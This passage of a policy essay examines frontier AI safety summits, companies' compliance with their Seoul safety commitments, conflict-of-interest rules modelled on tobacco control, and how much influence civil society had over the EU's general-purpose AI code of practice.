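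The US–China agenda includes both tasks, since the channel is for warnings and the definition of an incident is a rule. Suppose agents break into 100 foreign systems in a year and only five of the intrusions cause damage. If the two governments define an incident as an intrusion that causes damage, nobody has to report the other 95, some of which might have revealed a weakness in time to prevent the five. Independent experts could help with this definition months before anyone uses the channel, and with Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release. The promise about military decisions restricts the two governments' own armed forces, so the companies' conflict of interest matters less there, though it still affects firms that sell to the military.

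The largest proposal for rule-making comes from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries. They want common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. The IPS Journal article argues that the Security Council should have considered this proposal. Governments could use a small closed meeting to warn one another long before they agree on such an agency. But the urgency of those warnings doesn't justify negotiating the agency in secret.

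### The tobacco convention as a model

Even honest developers have a conflict of interest over rules. Suppose a proposed test delays a model by three months and costs its developer $500 million in sales, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who are spared an accident. A well-meaning executive will still look harder for flaws in the test than for reasons to make it longer. She also knows more about the model than the officials do, so her objections are hard for them to check.

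Tobacco control offers the clearest legal model for keeping such people out of rule-making. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty of 2003, has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 obliges them, when they make health policy on tobacco, to "protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The article is a single sentence, so in 2008 the parties adopted guidelines on how to apply it. The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, and tell governments to:

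- deal with the industry only as far as regulation strictly requires, and in public where possible
- refuse any voluntary code that the industry offers as a substitute for enforceable law
- keep the industry's employees off bodies that set tobacco policy, and out of national delegations to the treaty's meetings
- make companies report on matters such as production, revenue and lobbying
- treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other

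An equivalent rule for frontier AI would have prevented Britain from seating ten companies with the leaders at Bletchley to work out a joint plan for testing, and Trump from accepting the accord in place of a law. State-backed laboratories such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute would count as industry.

A full Article 5.3 for AI still seems to have no prominent backer. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has no such clause. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compares technology companies with tobacco companies, but it is about the funding of university research. Others have asked for only parts of the model. For example, the guests who signed the communique at Bletchley rejected voluntary measures. Görgen objects that companies which concealed their own incidents now want to draft the rules for reporting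 them.

### How far the comparison holds

The comparison's biggest weakness is that tobacco control didn't depend on knowledge that only the companies had. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer without help from cigarette makers, by comparing the smoking habits of hospital patients with and without the disease. Governments could later tax cigarettes and restrict advertising without knowing how a factory worked. But a regulator can't wait for patients to fall ill to find out whether an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen, and only the developer has the model.

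Tobacco companies had secrets too, including their own research on nicotine. Lawsuits in the United States made much of this public by forcing the companies to hand over internal documents. Outsiders can also study an AI system once it is in use, as Transluce did. The tobacco model therefore suits AI systems on the market better than those still in the laboratory.

Cigarettes also harm people who use them as the maker intends, which is why the guidelines call the conflict irreconcilable. Frontier models have uses that governments want to encourage, and a developer would suffer if its own model caused a disaster, so its interests partly match the public's. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer can lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. The developer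 would save money by refusing a $300 million precaution that removes the danger, although the public would be $700 million better off with it.

### Developers as witnesses

Governments can keep companies out of the drafting and still get their knowledge, for example by legally requiring them to disclose it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, and fine providers that refuse.

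Another option is to call developers as witnesses, as a British parliamentary committee did with four of them in October 2026. Witnesses answer questions, then leave others to write the rules. Even the tobacco guidelines allow this, since they permit any contact that is needed for regulation. The IPS Journal article mentions a similar arrangement under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one". The country under review can dispute the assessment but can't block it.

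The same article quotes Kratsios telling the Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Compulsory disclosure only partly answers this objection. Officials have to know which documents to ask for, and they may misread a test result that an engineer could have explained. A company also can't disclose an intrusion it hasn't noticed, though the law could require it to look for intrusions.

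Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The EU can make demands of American developers because they want to sell in its large market. Kenya has much less leverage, and its ministers can't summon OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to Nairobi. A summit that developers attend may be such a country's only chance to question them directly. This is a good reason to invite developers to answer questions, but it doesn't entitle them to draft the rules.

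It also matters who chooses the witness. Görgen cites a New York Times report that months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees had warned managers that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A company that picks its own representative is unlikely to send one of those employees, but a committee that can summon people by name could call them.

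## Do small meetings reach agreements that are kept?

A summit can succeed at reaching an agreement, at making it demanding, and at getting participants to keep it. These goals often conflict. Ten companies could promise within minutes to take safety seriously, and nobody would catch them breaking the promise because it requires so little. A promise to withhold any model that fails a named test would take much longer to negotiate and be far easier to break. Judging meetings by how many agreements they reach, or how few are broken, therefore favours those that produce the weakest commitments.

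### What became of the Bletchley agreements

The Bletchley declaration succeeded as an agreement, since the EU and 28 countries signed it, including the United States and China. According to the UK government, it set out an initial common understanding of frontier AI and its risks and committed the signatories to build the evidence together. They have largely kept that promise by holding more summits and supporting research, but it would have been hard to break. The declaration also came out on the first day, so diplomats must have settled most of the wording before the meeting began. The size of the meeting probably had little to do with the agreement.

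At the leaders' session on the second day, governments and companies made a more demanding agreement to test new models together, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. But the wording was loose. Companies would support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models, and countries would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned in the UK government's closing press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

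Google was in the leaders' session that agreed on testing models before release. Britain set up its testing institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and Google gave it earlier generations of its Gemini models to evaluate, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Google later said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model on 25 March 2025. Testing after release may still find a danger, but too late to prevent the public from being exposed to it. This case shows that the plan depended on each company's goodwill, but not how often other companies also shared models only after release.

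Bletchley's third product, the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, has the best record, with two full editions so far. Each country at Bletchley was supposed to have a representative on the report's advisory panel, but the latest panel has none from the United States. The report was also the easiest promise for developers to accept, because no company had to change its plans.

Participants at Bletchley discussed several tougher ideas and put them off to later summits. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or letting governments test models early in training. These suggestions are some evidence that people spoke freely, but doing so did not lead them to agree on the ideas.

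### What companies promised in Seoul

Six months later, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, is dated 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, so this deal too was reached before most of the summit's discussions. The summit may have helped by giving negotiators a deadline.

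The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes well beyond what companies accepted at Bletchley. Each company undertook to:

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't
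- explain publicly how governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in its risk assessments, if they do
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit, nearly nine months later

The last item was specific enough for an outsider to check, but most of the others were not. Each company sets its own thresholds, considers outside tests "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The text also doesn't assign anyone to check whether the companies comply.

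Outside groups took on the job instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts four companies that joined after Seoul, for a total of 20, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its running list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sorts them as follows:

- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI
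- **Published something narrower:** IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices
- **Published no framework:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), written nine months after the deadline, also puts the number of signatories without a proper framework at eight. The eight included all three Chinese signatories and Inflection AI, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris.

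The companies from the leaders' session at Bletchley did better than the other signatories, as we would expect if small meetings make people keep their word. Nine of the 20 signatories were in that session, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, and seven of the nine published a framework, compared with five of the other eleven. But if publishing had nothing to do with that session, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Several of the nine also had a head start, because seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already published safety policies in the week before Bletchley.

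A comparison with promises made outside the summits also suggests that the meeting itself mattered little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. Those six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also all published frameworks after Seoul. The forum produces technical reports to help companies carry out such pledges, and its members are rich and closely watched. Any of these factors could explain why these companies do better on both sets of promises.

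### Whether the frameworks commit anyone to anything

Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the rest of the promise. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, announced that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of their promise. It named xAI, Mistral and Meta, although METR lists Meta as having published a framework. The two counts are consistent because The Midas Project also judged what the documents contained.

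In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that the wording is often too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments. They work for SaferAI, which wants strict risk management, so they may score harshly, but readers can check for themselves whether the wording is vague.

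At Seoul, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. He was partly right, since anyone can now see which companies published a framework, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some outside assessments. But nobody can judge whether a company respected a threshold that it never defined precisely.

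Whether a company has kept a commitment can depend on the wording, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Two weeks after the release, Fortune found that Google had published no model card, a document in which companies usually report safety tests. Google also didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter and made the same charge in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments, and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

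The lawmakers have a stronger case on Google's failure to answer questions than on its late model card. The Seoul text requires "public transparency" but sets no deadline, so Google could argue that publishing the card late still met the requirement. Google has less excuse for not answering in April, because the text requires companies to explain how governments are involved in assessing their models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google had made similar promises to the White House and under a G7 code. These other promises make the breach look worse, but they also mean that nobody can tell which promise Google was keeping when it did publish.

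A later case concerns the strongest Seoul clause, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4. In February 2026 Semafor reported that version 3.0 had dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul clause. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds, and that the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why.

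In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0 of its framework, though it still rated the framework as comparatively detailed. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on severe risks, found that five large developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but some of these lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also noted that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching, so the companies may have been preparing for the law more than keeping their Seoul commitments.

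Research on climate clubs predicts retreats like Anthropic's, because nothing in the Seoul commitments made one company's restraint depend on another's. A smaller meeting wouldn't have fixed that, but promises that tied each company's restraint to the others' might have.

### Paris and New Delhi

The larger summits attracted more signatures. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement in February 2025, and more than 90 signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The United States and Britain were the most important countries that didn't sign in Paris. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

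China's decisions to sign haven't tracked the size of the meeting either. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and signed again in Paris. Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government. Small meetings, like large ones, can therefore fail to get a major power's signature.

The larger summits seem to have demanded less, at least on severe risks. The plan for government testing came from Bletchley, and the company thresholds came from Seoul. The Balanced Economy Project complained that the United States and China refused to accept binding obligations in New Delhi. It is too early to judge whether countries have kept the New Delhi declaration, which is less than a year old.

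Four summits are too few to tell whether the small ones got more done because of their size. The two small summits took place in 2023 and 2024, while Biden was US president, and were mainly about safety. The two large ones took place in 2025 and 2026, under Trump, and had much broader themes. Trump had been in office for only three weeks when the Paris summit began, and a shorter guest list would hardly have changed his government's view of AI regulation. Any of these differences could explain the results as well as size does.

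Britain's refusal is slightly more informative, because it had hosted the Bletchley summit. Supporters of small meetings can argue that Britain wanted specifics, and that any text 60 governments would accept was bound to be too vague for it. But the Bletchley declaration was vague too, and Britain wrote much of it. Britain had also changed governments between the two summits.

### What happens when a committee's words become public

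The summits can't settle whether privacy makes people more candid, so the better evidence comes from elsewhere. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses game theory to compare public and private bargaining. A negotiator whose public is watching may hold out for tough terms to prove her loyalty, even if she knows a compromise would serve the public better. In private she can accept the compromise, but then the public can't tell whether she did so for the public's benefit or her own. Stasavage found support for his model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should debate in public, and in a more recent dispute about opening up the EU's Council of Ministers. These cases can show that the theory is plausible, but they don't measure how much difference privacy makes.

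Transcripts from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, let researchers compare what the same people said when they thought their words were private and when they knew they would be published. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and its members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon extended this to all future meetings, with a delay of five years.

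Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied meetings from 1989 to 1997 in which Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their opinions, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even allowing for the state of the economy, but their voting didn't change. Meade and Stasavage treat the votes as a check because they had always been public. If members had come to agree with Greenspan more often, dissenting votes should have become rarer too.

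Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts from the same years. They focused on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, and separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the more spontaneous discussion of what to do. After 1993, the meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches. In the discussion of what to do, the average member spoke about 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

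Some of this may have other causes. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions, and the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more need to build a reputation, so publicity should affect them most.

Publication seems to have both helped and harmed the discussion. In the prepared part, newer members used more figures and covered more topics, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. In the spontaneous part, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. Hansen and colleagues then measured a member's influence by whether other members later took up the topics he or she had raised. Newer members gained influence after 1993, so better preparation seems to have helped at least as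 much as greater conformity hurt. Greenspan had feared that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and this result suggests he was too pessimistic.

These studies offer some support for holding frontier safety talks in private. A company's safety researcher or an official from a small country might well ask fewer awkward questions if she expected them to be published. But the committee had the same 19 seats before and after 1993, so the studies measure only the effect of publicity. They don't test whether 20 people are more candid than 150, or whether an executive says less when a trade unionist is in the room.

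The committee is also very different from a summit. Its members work for one institution, share a legal duty, meet eight times a year and have to reach a decision each time. Summit delegates represent rival countries and companies, may never meet again and can leave without deciding anything. The committee's transcripts came out after five years, while a leak from a summit can be published the next morning, which might frighten people more. The transcripts also leave out private conversations, so if members moved their real arguments there before the meeting, they may have stayed more candid than the studies suggest.

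An agreement made in private can also harm people who weren't there. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization, where governments first try to settle in private consultations. Evidence suggests that settlements are more likely behind closed doors, but the study argues that privacy also lets the two governments strike deals at other countries' expense, and it looks for this in product-level trade data. Similarly, two countries with large AI developers might agree on light testing that suits them both, while the risk of an accident falls on everyone.

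### The evidence that would settle it

Comparing more summits won't soon show whether companies keep more of the promises they make in small meetings. Suppose they keep 70% of those promises and 50% of the ones they make in large meetings. A researcher would need about 90 promises of each kind to detect even that large a difference reliably, and more if promises from the same meeting tend to be kept or broken together, as they probably do.

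A host could learn faster by experimenting within one summit. Geneva's organisers could give a dozen working groups the same question, such as how soon a developer must report an incident. They would randomly choose which groups had 20 members or 60, and which met in private. Experts who didn't know which group had written each proposal could score how much the proposal would require. This would test how well people reach agreement in different settings, but not whether they keep their agreements, because a working group's proposals aren't binding.

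Checking whether a promise was kept is possible only if it includes a date, a measurable action and somebody named in advance to check it. To show what the meeting itself changed, governments would also have to publish the draft that existed beforehand. For Bletchley and Seoul, these drafts may be the most important missing evidence. If the final texts hardly differ from them, neither the size of the meeting nor the guest list had much effect on the texts, and the negotiations that mattered took place earlier, among even fewer people.

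## Does a seat at the table bring influence?

If diplomats settle most of a summit's text in advance, a participant who joins on the opening day can change little of it. Officials may still listen to her and record her objections. But she has influence only if her presence changes the decision, and no one can check this directly by observing the same meeting without her.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for telling these situations apart comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American housing department on involving residents in its programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. She had seen officials set up residents' committees that could decide nothing and then cite them as proof of public support. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power ordinary people have over the outcome.

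| Rung | What happens | A possible equivalent at a safety summit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use people's presence as a sign of approval | The host names a charity as a supporter of a text it never saw |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat objections as a problem in the objectors | Critics get a course on why AI is good for them |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain, and people listen | A briefing after the text is final |
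| 4. Consultation | People give their views, with no promise that these will count | A workshop or a written submission |
| 5. Placation | A few people get seats, but others can outvote or ignore them | Three campaigners in a room of ministers and executives |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate, and neither can change the deal alone | Joint drafting, with the agreement of both sides needed |
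| 7. Delegated power | People hold most of the votes, or a veto | A panel of outsiders that can block a text |
| 8. Citizen control | People run the programme themselves | Civil society convenes the talks and decides |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her eight-rung ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Someone invited to the talks is only present on the first three rungs, is heard on the fourth and fifth, and can insist on a change only from the sixth up.

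Power is different from influence, though. A guest on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder can change a minister's mind with a good argument, and someone with an equal vote can lose every time. Arnstein admitted that the real world might need 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc. She sympathized with residents who wanted more power. That position makes more sense for people whose street the city plans to demolish than for a charity at a meeting about biological weapons.

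### 600,000 people and one closed day

The Indian government strongly claimed that the New Delhi summit of February 2026 was open. Two months beforehand, S. Krishnan, the senior official in charge, called AI a "multi-stakeholder effort" in which companies, academics and civil society all had to "do their bit" (CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025)). About 14 countries were co-chairing working groups with India, and the organisers had received more than 700 proposals for events. AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI* reports that three contests attracted over 15,000 registrations from 135 countries. The organisers could later also cite about 600,000 visitors.

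Some of these channels gave civil society a real hearing. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group that is often critical of technology companies, took part in three consultations held by the working group chairs. It also organised a closed discussion with the Australian government and others on public control of data. Global Network Initiative credits the hosts with including civil society sessions in the main programme, and it held its own side event for more than 400 people.

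Access was more restricted on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke and the heads of the large AI companies attended. Gaurav (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only*, reported that only registered delegates and invitees with valid badges could enter. Krishnan closed the exhibition that day because around 20 heads of state were coming and he didn't want the security restrictions to inconvenience the public. He extended it by a day to compensate.

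The Global Network Initiative writes that civil society "was not permitted to attend" that day. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made a similar complaint in New Delhi. She praised the summit as the first in the series not to be by invitation only, but objected that civil society was missing from the main discussions when the chief executives were there.

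The rules that Gaurav reports don't mention civil society, so a campaigner with an invitation could presumably have gone in. The complaint is therefore about who was invited. Krishnan's explanation justifies keeping exhibition visitors away from heads of state, but it doesn't explain why the security arrangements could accommodate executives and not rights groups, who would have needed only a few more badges.

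The programme shows a similar pattern. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analysed 793 public events the day before the summit opened. Government bodies helped organise about 40%, and multinational companies and industry associations about 35%. If the two groups don't overlap, that leaves roughly 200 events for everybody else, far more than the eight roundtables at Bletchley. But chief executives had a roundtable and leaders had a plenary, while labour leaders and human rights groups had no comparable session at which they could speak to heads of state. Alanoca and Okolo add that the panel on which Nelson spoke was the last on the final day and was held in a distant room.

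Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* called strong engagement with civil society on rights "woefully absent from the start". This is too harsh on the event as a whole, which included consultations and side events, but it is a fairer description of the result. The Global Network Initiative found that the declaration failed to address human rights and created no way to track the voluntary promises, although civil society groups on its side had asked for both. On Arnstein's ladder, most of the groups in New Delhi were on the consultation rung.

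Even admission on 19 February might not have moved them higher on the agenda, because the host had already settled it. Krishnan had said in December that India was trying to "move away from the emphasis on safety".

### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The European Union tried a much more structured form of participation when it wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, including frontier ones. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for the companies that provide these models. The code is voluntary and describes one way to meet those duties until technical standards are ready. The drafting process gives better evidence than a summit about whether participants had influence, because the drafters published successive versions of the text.

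Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, in four working groups, wrote the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Schaake had earlier been a guest at Bletchley, where she chaired a roundtable and signed the critics' communique. About 1,000 participants commented on the code in plenary sessions, workshops and writing, and the drafters had received nearly 430 submissions by the time of the first draft.

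Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice favoured technology companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises their investigation, which drew on interviews and lobbying papers. It reports that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which 15 American technology firms attended. Civil society groups, publishers and small companies were mostly limited in workshops to upvoting questions and comments with emojis on an online platform. In June the same two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, alleging that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

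Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offers dedicated workshops to model providers and to representatives of member states. According to the same notice, the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. So the Commission was aware of the imbalance, or at least of the need for smaller meetings with other groups, but model providers had a channel of their own.

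Some people in industry thought civil society was in charge. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the planned rules as overly prescriptive. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) also judged the process mostly inclusive. But experts in the working groups said the Commission became markedly less transparent from about the third draft onwards, when the hardest choices remained.

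The Commission wanted the companies to sign the code, and their ability to refuse may have been a bigger advantage than the workshops. Suppose a strict code would prevent 10 units of harm per signatory and four of ten developers would sign it, while a looser one would prevent 6 units per signatory and nine would sign. The strict code would prevent 40 units in total and the looser one 54, so even a drafter with no sympathy for the companies might choose the looser text. BEUC couldn't make a similar threat because its signature wasn't needed.

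The companies' threat had limits, since a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act. Most Western providers eventually signed or said they would, and Torchio and Goodger counted only one refusal among the largest companies. The providers may have been willing to sign because the drafters had conceded a good deal, or because the code was reasonable from the start.

### One demand through four drafts

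Many civil society participants wanted the code to treat risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as seriously as the risk of a biological attack. They had a good legal argument, because the AI Act requires extra precautions against "systemic risk" and its definition of the term expressly includes harm to fundamental rights.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second, in December, split the list into two tiers. It put nuclear risks and loss of oversight in the upper tier and risks to fundamental rights in the lower one, called "additional risks for consideration".

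In March 2025 the third draft further weakened the wording of the lower tier, to "other types of risks for potential consideration". Torchio and Goodger write that discrimination had already become optional in the second draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) dates the downgrading of rights to the third draft, so the sources disagree about when discrimination moved. Either way, none of these risks was on the compulsory list by the third draft.

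For each compulsory risk on that list, a company had to define levels of danger, including one it would not accept, and have a procedure for withholding a model. For an optional risk, it had to do this only if it selected the risk itself. The code required outside assessors to examine the risks the company had selected, but didn't require them to look for ones it had missed.

The drafters read the AI Act as covering only risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, and thought other laws dealt better with the rest. CDT replied that most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller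 ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination does arise from advanced capabilities.

Protests came from several directions within a few weeks:

- CAIDP, a policy research group that belonged to three of the four working groups, warned that the draft was moving further away from the spirit of the Act.
- Civil society participants sent a joint letter. It argued that the draft departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio, one of the code's own drafters, chairs (5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025)).
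- Members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the drafts were rewriting a law which elected legislators had agreed (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

American officials and companies were meanwhile pressing for a weaker code.

The final version, of 10 July 2025, dropped the two tiers, and Torchio and Goodger welcomed the change. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess those they identify. Torchio and Goodger therefore go slightly too far when they write that the code no longer distinguishes between systemic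 risks. A company has to consider whether its model threatens fundamental rights, but it can still conclude that the threat isn't systemic. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to name discrimination explicitly.

Civil society thus recovered part of what it had lost since the first draft. The joint letter may not have been the reason, since the participants had been in the working groups since the autumn and their seats hadn't prevented the downgrading. The legislators' protest was new, and they could say with some authority what their own law meant. The Act's definition probably mattered too, because a code that ignored it would have been open to legal challenge. The published texts don't show which of these influenced the drafters, and they may have changed their minds on the merits.

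In a second change, the final text left out the first draft's protection for *whistleblowers*, employees who report wrongdoing. Civil society had the same seats in both disputes but got different results, so something other than the seats must explain the difference.

### What researchers have measured

A single case can't show how often advocacy groups succeed. Political scientists have studied this longer in environmental talks, which such groups have attended in large numbers for decades.

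Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell's *NGO Diplomacy* (2008) distinguishes participation from influence. To establish influence, a researcher has to trace whether a group's information or pressure changed what negotiators discussed, what positions they took and what they wrote, and then ask what would have happened without the group. Betsill judged that environmental groups had moderate influence on the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. They affected the bargaining but had little effect on the text. They had wanted rich countries to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, but the treaty required a cut of about 5% by 2008–2012.

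Thomas Bernauer, Tobias Böhmelt and Vally Koubi found in a statistical study, *Is There a Democracy–Civil Society Paradox in Global Environmental Governance?* (2013), that environmental groups on average made countries more likely to ratify environmental treaties. The effect was weaker in more democratic countries. One explanation they give is that groups in a democracy face more competition from other interests. However, this is influence on governments at home, and groups do not need a seat at an international meeting to have it.

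For *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Jonas Tallberg and colleagues surveyed more than 400 groups active in five international organisations and interviewed officials. Groups gained influence mainly by giving officials information they needed in return for access to decision-makers. This suggests that a seat is most useful to a group that has information the hosts lack, such as Transluce's discovery of the intrusions that OpenAI had missed. The survey's obvious weakness is that groups may overrate their own influence, and those that believe they have none may not reply.

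In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Business groups got what they wanted less often than citizen groups did, largely because business was defending existing rules against a Commission that wanted to change them. A voluntary code is a less favourable setting for citizen groups, since companies can refuse to sign.

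All this research has trouble establishing cause and effect, because governments choose whom to let in. Some governments, for example, put campaigners on their national delegations to climate talks. Suppose that, of 100 countries, 30 are keen on climate policy and 70 are reluctant. Twenty of the keen countries and ten of the reluctant ones bring a campaigner. With or without a campaigner, 80% of the keen countries and 20% of the reluctant ones adopt a strict policy, so the campaigners make no difference. Yet 18 of the 30 countries with campaigners (60%) adopt a strict policy, compared with 20 of the 70 without (29%). A researcher who didn't know which governments were keen would credit the campaigners with roughly doubling the rate.

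Statistical controls can reduce this error only if somebody has measured how keen each government was beforehand. The opposite error can occur if hosts invite their loudest critics to quieten them. The meetings with the most critics will then be those where critics were least likely to succeed, so their influence will look smaller than it is. There have been too few frontier safety talks so far to analyse either error statistically.

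### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI gave civil society a higher formal position than any summit has. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practice with outsiders. They promised to split its board seats equally between companies and non-companies, which is a partnership in Arnstein's terms.

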